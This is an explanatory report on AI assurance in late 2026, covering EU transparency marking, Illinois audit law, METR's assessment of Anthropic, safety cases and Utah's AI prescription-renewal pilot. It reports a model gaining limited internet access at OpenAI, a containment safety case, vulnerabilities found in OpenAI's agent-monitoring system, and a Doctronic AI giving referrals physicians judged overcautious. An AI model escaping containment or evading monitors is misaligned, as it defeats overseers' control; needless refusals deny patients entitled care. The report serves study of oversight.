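Since August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, users of deepfakes to label them, and generated content to carry a machine-readable mark, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

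One method attaches to the file a signed record of which tool made it. Anyone can check the signature, but a screenshot of the content doesn't include the record. A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In a simple text watermark, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before it generates each token, then makes tokens from the first half slightly more likely. Ordinary text uses tokens from that half about 50% of the time. If marked text does so 65% of the time, a passage of 200 tokens will contain about 130 of them instead of 100. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 10,000 would reach 130. With 20 tokens, the expected counts are 13 for marked text and 10 for unmarked text, and about one unmarked passage in eight would reach 13, so short texts are difficult to identify.

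*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on marking. OpenAI, one of the signatories, uses both methods, has extended them to audio and plans to add text. The recruitment firm's assistant produces text, so the firm should ask its supplier whether that text carries a mark. If the assistant's summary says a candidate has no degree when she has two, the summary is false even if it is correctly marked.

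The ban on nudification apps, in force since 2 December 2026, concerns the category of an output. It covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and a parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- The system is intended to produce such material.
- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

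This comes close to a region claim, since it concerns what a system will produce for any user who tries. But the Omnibus accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood, so a provider doesn't have to prove that the system can never produce such an image. Software can't tell from an image whether the person in it consented. Under the law, apps intended for consensual intimate images should therefore collect evidence of consent separately.

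### Are the records worth having?

Critics can object that the Act certifies paperwork, because the firm writes the documentation, chooses the tests and assesses itself. A well-documented assistant could still be bad at judging candidates. The US National Academies committee raised the same objection to process-based approval of safety-critical software. Test scores are a weak safeguard if the applications change or the test misses the problem. The experiments on altered training updates showed that targeted changes to a model can leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged, so the firm's declared 92% does not rule them out.

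Supporters can reply that records let people find faults, correct them and hold someone responsible. Suppose the assistant gives low scores to people with foreign degrees, and a rejected candidate complains to her country's equality body. Under the amended Act, that body can obtain the firm's documentation through the national market surveillance authority. Signed test reports would show whether the firm had tested the assistant on foreign degrees and what it found. If the firm had found the bias and sold the assistant anyway, the report would be evidence against it. The authority could then order a correction that benefits every later applicant. The candidate can also ask the employer to explain the main reasons for the decision and the assistant's role in it.

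This works well for faults that affect many people in the same way, but less well for a single wrong score, because the firm's documents may contain nothing about that case. Providers and employers must keep logs for at least six months, but the Act doesn't require them to log every prompt and answer, so the logs may not include the candidate's score.

The reply also depends on authorities that can investigate. National authorities will supervise this firm's assistant, whereas the AI Office will generally supervise products that a model developer builds on its own model. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. Somebody also has to suspect a problem. Investigators examine every airliner crash, but a wrongly rejected candidate usually doesn't know that the assistant made a mistake.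 Employers could find such mistakes by having recruiters regularly review a random sample of the assistant's rejections.

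## Independent audits of frontier developers

Most EU providers of high-risk AI will assess themselves, but from 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It is the first US state to do so (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Such audits provide assurance about a developer's processes, and some also test how a system behaves. Because they assess organisations and systems, even a perfect result does not guarantee any individual output.

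### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 405B would fall well short of this threshold, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Act requires audits only for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

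From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from models used only by its own staff. A risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The audit therefore does not cover errors such as a wrong dose that harms one patient.

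The auditor examines whether the company has followed its framework and met the Act's related duties, such as publishing a report on each new model. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and to have a senior committee review the results before release. The auditor can check when the tests took place, read the results and compare them with the committee's minutes. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must also describe its own methods and conflicts of interest.

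Auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the Act. The company may require them to read sensitive documents on its premises without taking notes. The Act doesn't say whether "materials" includes the models themselves, so an auditor who wants to run tests may have to argue that they are necessary.

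Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. State officials can request the report, but the Act lets the company redact their copy too.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act in court, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework, so an auditor's report that a company deviated from its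 framework could become evidence in court.

The main weakness is that each company writes the framework its auditor uses to judge it. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer could comply fully while setting its danger threshold so high that no model ever reaches it. Similarly, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX met its requirements, but those requirements were wrong.

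### Other states and the federal government

Illinois took most of its definitions and thresholds from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither of those laws requires an audit. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and that developers of certified systems have a defence in lawsuits over injuries. California's AB 1405, as introduced the same year, proposed that AI auditors register with the state.

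Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of early December. Each would set up evaluations and let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If a federal law requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits, the Illinois Act lets the state accept compliance with that law instead.

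For now, federal checks before release depend on a "voluntary framework" that the president ordered in June 2026. Under it, companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to share information about the framework, so the framework gives customers little to rely on.

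Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence publicly pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge to "partner" with an evaluator leaves open what the evaluator may see and publish, and those terms determine how much an assessment is worth.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, make fewer assumptions, and examine the whole organisation.

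| Level | What an auditor can conclude | What the auditor needs | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system has the stated properties, if the company's information is accurate | Access to the system and some non-public information | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | The company manages its risks as it says, with less reliance on its word | Much more non-public information about the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
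| AAL-3 | The same, with few assumptions left unchecked | Deep access to all relevant systems and processes | No |
| AAL-4 | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything that matters | Evidence that would expose deliberate deception | No |

The information could include a model's weights and internal workings, training records, figures on how the company uses its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff.

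Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for technical and organisational reasons. The technical difficulty is clearest at AAL-4, where an auditor can't just trust the company's own records. A dishonest developer could show the auditor a safer model than the one its customers use, or omit a training run from its records. Cryptographic evidence of training could help expose this, but no such system yet works for a whole frontier run. The organisational difficulty is that a company would have to open nearly everything to outsiders while protecting its secrets. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to solve these problems.

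Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from more audits. Still, they place the best current practice, including some of their own work, on the lowest of the four levels.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the most detailed recent example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The answer matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.

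#### What METR could see

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR as saying that it also received forecasts for a future model and that its access to data was "unprecedented". However, the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

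#### What METR found

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It then calculated

acceleration = rate of progress since October 2025 / rate from March 2024 to October 2025

The result depends on which models and methods go into the calculation:

| Basis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
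| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and other causes alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2.

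These figures come from tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how well they reflect ability in messier real work. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

#### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say when redactions affected its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details about bottlenecks and, as Cotra points out, METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Readers can therefore see how METR arrived at its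 figure of 1.9 but can't check the reasoning behind its figure of 80%.

Redactions don't always remove much of importance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The material redacted from the report was not important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

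#### Disagreement with the August risk report

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

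METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey on the use of AI was small and hard to interpret.

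The true figure could have been above or below the threshold of 2, since METR's own interval for the later period runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The public wording was still misleading because it left out the company's own doubt about a figure very close to the threshold. An outsider with access to both versions could notice the omission, but testing the model would not have revealed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

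#### Which level the assessment reached

METR's assessment seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, though the placement is a matter of judgement. The confidential data and interviews resemble AAL-2, but METR answered only one question about one company, relied largely on data that Anthropic had produced, and could not stop Anthropic from dropping a check. AAL-4 would require METR to rule out that Anthropic was hiding something important, which it had no way to do.

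### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of offshore oil platforms in Britain have had to write them since the early 1990s. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to public release. The company had paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet.

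The controls that OpenAI introduced after the pause can illustrate how such an argument works. The main claim might be that a model in training will not damage computers outside the company. It could rest on these supporting claims:

- The training environment has no live connection to the internet. The evidence would be network settings and records of traffic.
- The barriers around it hold even against a capable model. OpenAI has its strongest models test them continually.
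- Staff can halt a model that does get out. OpenAI's central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The argument has two weaknesses. The third claim helps only if somebody notices the problem and gives the order, and software can do a lot of damage in 35 seconds. The second claim depends on whether the models that test the barriers try as hard as a model attempting to escape would.

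Doubts also add up. If all the supporting claims must be true and pᵢ is the confidence in claim i, then

confidence in the main claim ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)

With 95% confidence in each of three necessary claims, the confidence that all three are true is at least 85%. With ten claims, the minimum is 50%. Independent safeguards that can each prevent the harm alone raise the minimum, but then their independence also needs evidence.

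A safety case is more useful to an auditor than a list of completed procedures, because the auditor can look for a missing hazard or a step in the argument that doesn't follow. The Illinois Act doesn't require safety cases, but a developer could promise them in its framework, and the auditor would then have to check that it wrote them.

### Objections to audits, and proposed remedies

#### Auditors depend on the companies they audit

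Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. But an auditor who writes a harsh report could lose next year's contract, and the Act does not stop a developer from looking for a more lenient auditor.

There is good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors distorts audits, and that changing this arrangement helps. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with more than 400 factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned some auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck a share of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to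 falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so legislators could fund auditors in a similar way.

Brundage and colleagues also propose alternative ways to pay auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. The waiting periods address a real problem. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague review that person's work.

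Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. A legal right to the necessary documents, like the one in Illinois, gives auditors more freedom to criticise.

#### Few people can do the work

METR spent about 27 person-weeks on one question at one company, whereas an Illinois audit will have to cover a company's whole framework. Few people know enough about frontier models to judge whether a dangerous-capability test was sound, and many of them already work for the developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form consortia to combine their specialists, and that the field create an accreditation scheme with endorsements for particular skills. Accreditation would help buyers recognise competent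 auditors, but training more of them will take years.

#### Findings go out of date

METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, just over 16 weeks after the date the review covered. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. If progress has doubled in speed, models now improve as much between yearly audits as they used to in two years. A new system prompt or safety filter can change a product's behaviour long before the next audit.

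The proposed remedy is to attach conditions to each finding. Auditors might state that their conclusion holds for a named model with certain safeguards switched on, and the conclusion would lapse if either changed. They would still periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as management. A major release or serious incident would trigger a new review, and software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but such a report does not trigger a new audit.

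#### An audit can become a checklist

An auditor can confirm that every required document exists without learning whether the safeguards work. Safety cases can fail in the same way. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

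Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and follow up unexpected problems. They also propose a public body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. Testing a safeguard directly can reveal flaws that a checklist confirming its existence would miss. Bot Mutiny reports that, in an exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for ways around the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

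## Prescription renewals in Utah: what a deployer can check

Few companies that build on a language model can inspect its training or send in a team like METR's, so they need other ways to find out whether it is safe enough for a particular job. Utah has needed such methods too since January 2026, when Doctronic's AI system began handling prescription renewal requests there. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), this is the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets AI legally take part in renewal decisions.

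American law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company to collect evidence, if the relevant regulator agrees. It signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, available as its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement limits what the system may do and has physicians review its decisions, but it requires no evidence about the model's training data or weights.

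### How a renewal works

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label.
2. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. A chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses.
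4. The system either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician.

The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

The approved list contains about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion doesn't cover every drug for which laboratory tests matter, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the same memo gives as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests matter.

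### Why a narrow task is easier to assure

A general medical chatbot has no complete specification, but a deployer can split the decision to renew a prescription into smaller questions, some of which have exact answers.

| Question | How to answer it | Available assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Is the drug on the approved list? | Look it up | A guarantee for each renewal |
| Do the name, drug and dose match the latest pharmacy record? | Compare them | A guarantee, if the record is right |
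| Must the patient see a clinician first? | Count earlier renewals | A guarantee, if the count is complete |
| Has the patient developed a side effect? | Interpret a conversation | A measured error rate |
| Is this still the right drug? | Medical judgement | A measured error rate, or a physician's decision |

Ordinary software, like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby propose, can answer the first three questions and block any renewal that fails. These per-output guarantees hold as long as every order passes through the software. The software should also copy the dose from the pharmacy record, because a model could misread the photo.

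People will still try to get around such rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that an outside team attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the system from prescribing controlled substances.

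Answering the last two questions in the table requires a measured error rate. The narrow task helps here too, because physicians can review whole decisions and take over doubtful cases.

### What 250 reviewed renewals can show

Under the original agreement, physicians had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review renewals after they had gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they would review 5–10% of all renewals each month.

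Suppose they found no errors in the first 250 cases. By the binomial bound used for abstention, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, with 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

At a 1.2% error rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 wrong ones. If another 1,000 reviews also found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.24%. Monthly samples would be less useful for catching rare mistakes. If the system made ten wrong renewals in a month, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

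The bound also applies only to the mix of drugs in the sample. If five of the 250 renewals were for blood thinners, and all five were correct, the upper bound for blood thinners would be 45%. The deployer can learn something about blood thinners from reviews of other drugs, since the system uses the same identity check and pharmacy lookup for all of them. But those reviews don't show whether the system recognises signs of internal bleeding, which it rarely needs to look for in someone renewing eye drops.

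Utah has since tightened this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can move to the second phase. Nine groups would require 2,250 reviews. To be 95% confident in all nine bounds at once, the state would have to raise each from 1.2% to about 2.1%.

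A risky drug can still get few reviews within its group. The original list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner. If the state groups medicines this way, most of the 250 reviews could concern aspirin.

### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The sample was small, and the figures came from Doctronic's own physicians. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

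| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – the first physician agreed | 655 |
| – only the second physician agreed | About 43 |
| – neither physician agreed | About 22 |
| The AI did not recommend renewal | 280 |
| – the physician agreed | 193 |
| – the physician found this overcautious | 87 |

The physicians had asked for more information in the 22 cases, so these were not necessarily mistakes. But because of them, the bound for a sample without errors doesn't apply. If neither physician accepted 8 out of 250 recommendations, the upper bound on the rate of such cases would be nearly 6%. Counting a renewal as acceptable when either physician agrees is also generous.

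In *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, State of Utah officials noted that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the reviewers judged renewals using information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer and the chatbot didn't ask, the AI and both physician reviewers could approve a dangerous renewal. To find such errors, reviewers would need to check a sample of decisions against patients' full medical records or follow up with the patients.

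### Doctors' objections and the state's replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and complained that the state had told it about the pilot only after the launch. Officials refused, replying in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but in later phases patients could receive drugs before any physician reviews the decision.

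*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, was particularly worried about blood thinners. Smith often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months. The state's memo proposed stricter rules for these drugs. The system would have to ask about bleeding, recent operations and new painkillers, and refer the patient to a physician if the answer to any of these questions was yes. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The state also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

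Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. In July, the only publication about Doctronic's technology was a study by the company's scientists, which compared its diagnoses with physicians' in 500 telehealth consultations. The diagnoses matched about 80% of the time, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether to renew an old prescription. The American College of Physicians wrote in a letter that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe to use independently.

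The state's strongest reply is that ordinary refills are imperfect too. In its memo, the state notes that busy clinics often approve them after little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Researchers have also linked patients' failure to take their medicines to about 125,000 American deaths a year. But the state concedes in the memo that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. In a fair test, physicians with full records would judge a mix of ordinary and AI renewals without knowing which were which.

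The pilot was still in its first phase in August. Its initial term ended in October, and it needed the office's approval to continue after that. Utah has also expanded the programme. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots, covering refills, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. According to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026), all three could eventually run without human review.

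According to the state's FAQ, the acne pilot has stricter conditions. The system can prescribe only certain creams and gels, and only to adults with milder acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The system can advance only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no hard stops over hundreds of cases.

### Who pays for a mistake

Utah requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. A physician's name appears on every prescription. Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy, but courts have not yet settled the company's responsibility, according to Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor quoted in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

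A company's terms of service can undermine such protection. In May, the state found that Doctronic's terms denied liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The FAQ now states that companies in the pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

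### What a buyer of a general model can obtain

A hospital or software company that wanted to build a similar service on somebody else's model could usually obtain the following:

| Evidence | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's test results and known risks for a named model | The tests may not resemble the buyer's task |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside body's finding that the company manages its AI work properly | It covers no model's answers |
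| Contract terms | Liability, data use and notice of changes | Compensation comes after the harm |
| Fixed version | A named model that the supplier promises not to change | The supplier will eventually retire it |
| Logs | A record of inputs, outputs and referrals | Somebody has to review them |
| The buyer's own tests | An error rate on the buyer's own cases | It holds only for that version and mix of cases |

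An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, not its models. An auditor checks, for example, that the company assesses risks, puts someone in charge of them and reviews its own performance. Each certificate has a stated scope, so the buyer should check that it includes the service on offer.

The buyer's own tests are the most useful item in the table, because only they measure performance on the buyer's task. The other items help keep those results valid or explain a failure. A log is much more useful if it records the model version, the instructions, the settings and the reason for each referral.

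### Why an update voids earlier tests

A test result applies only to the version the buyer tested. An updated model may be better on average but worse for one class of drugs. Its confidence scores may also mean something different. Suppose the old version was wrong in 1% of the cases it scored above 0.9. If the new version scores every case higher, the same threshold will let through cases the old version would have referred to a physician.

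An update can also be a small adjustment. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines, since physicians found many referrals overcautious. Suppose tuning turned all 87 overcautious referrals in the table of results into renewals, along with 10 of the 193 justified ones. About one in ten of these new renewals would be wrong, and earlier reviews of approved renewals would not have included any cases like them. Doctronic's agreement with the state anticipates regular updates, but its review phases are based on the number of patients and don't restart when the software changes.

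A proper re-test would involve these steps:

1. Freeze the new version, including its instructions, settings and drug data.
2. Run it on old cases with known correct decisions, and have physicians examine every decision that changed. If the new version asks different questions, old conversations won't contain the answers, so the tester also needs actors or simulated patients.
3. Collect fresh cases from current patients in each drug group. Old cases are not enough, because the developer may have used them to tune the system.
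4. Set new thresholds on some of the fresh cases and measure the error rate on the rest. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 renewals without an error.
5. Have physicians approve every renewal until the new version passes, and keep the old one available in case it fails.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

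Doctronic's system has no publicly known FDA authorisation. The company regards its work as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts think the system needs the FDA's approval. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought it, and an FDA spokesperson said in July that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots. A change plan would be easier to write for a renewal system than for a general medical chatbot, because the manufacturer could set a maximum rate of missed bleeding symptoms and test each update against it. Nobody could list every question patients might ask a general chatbot.
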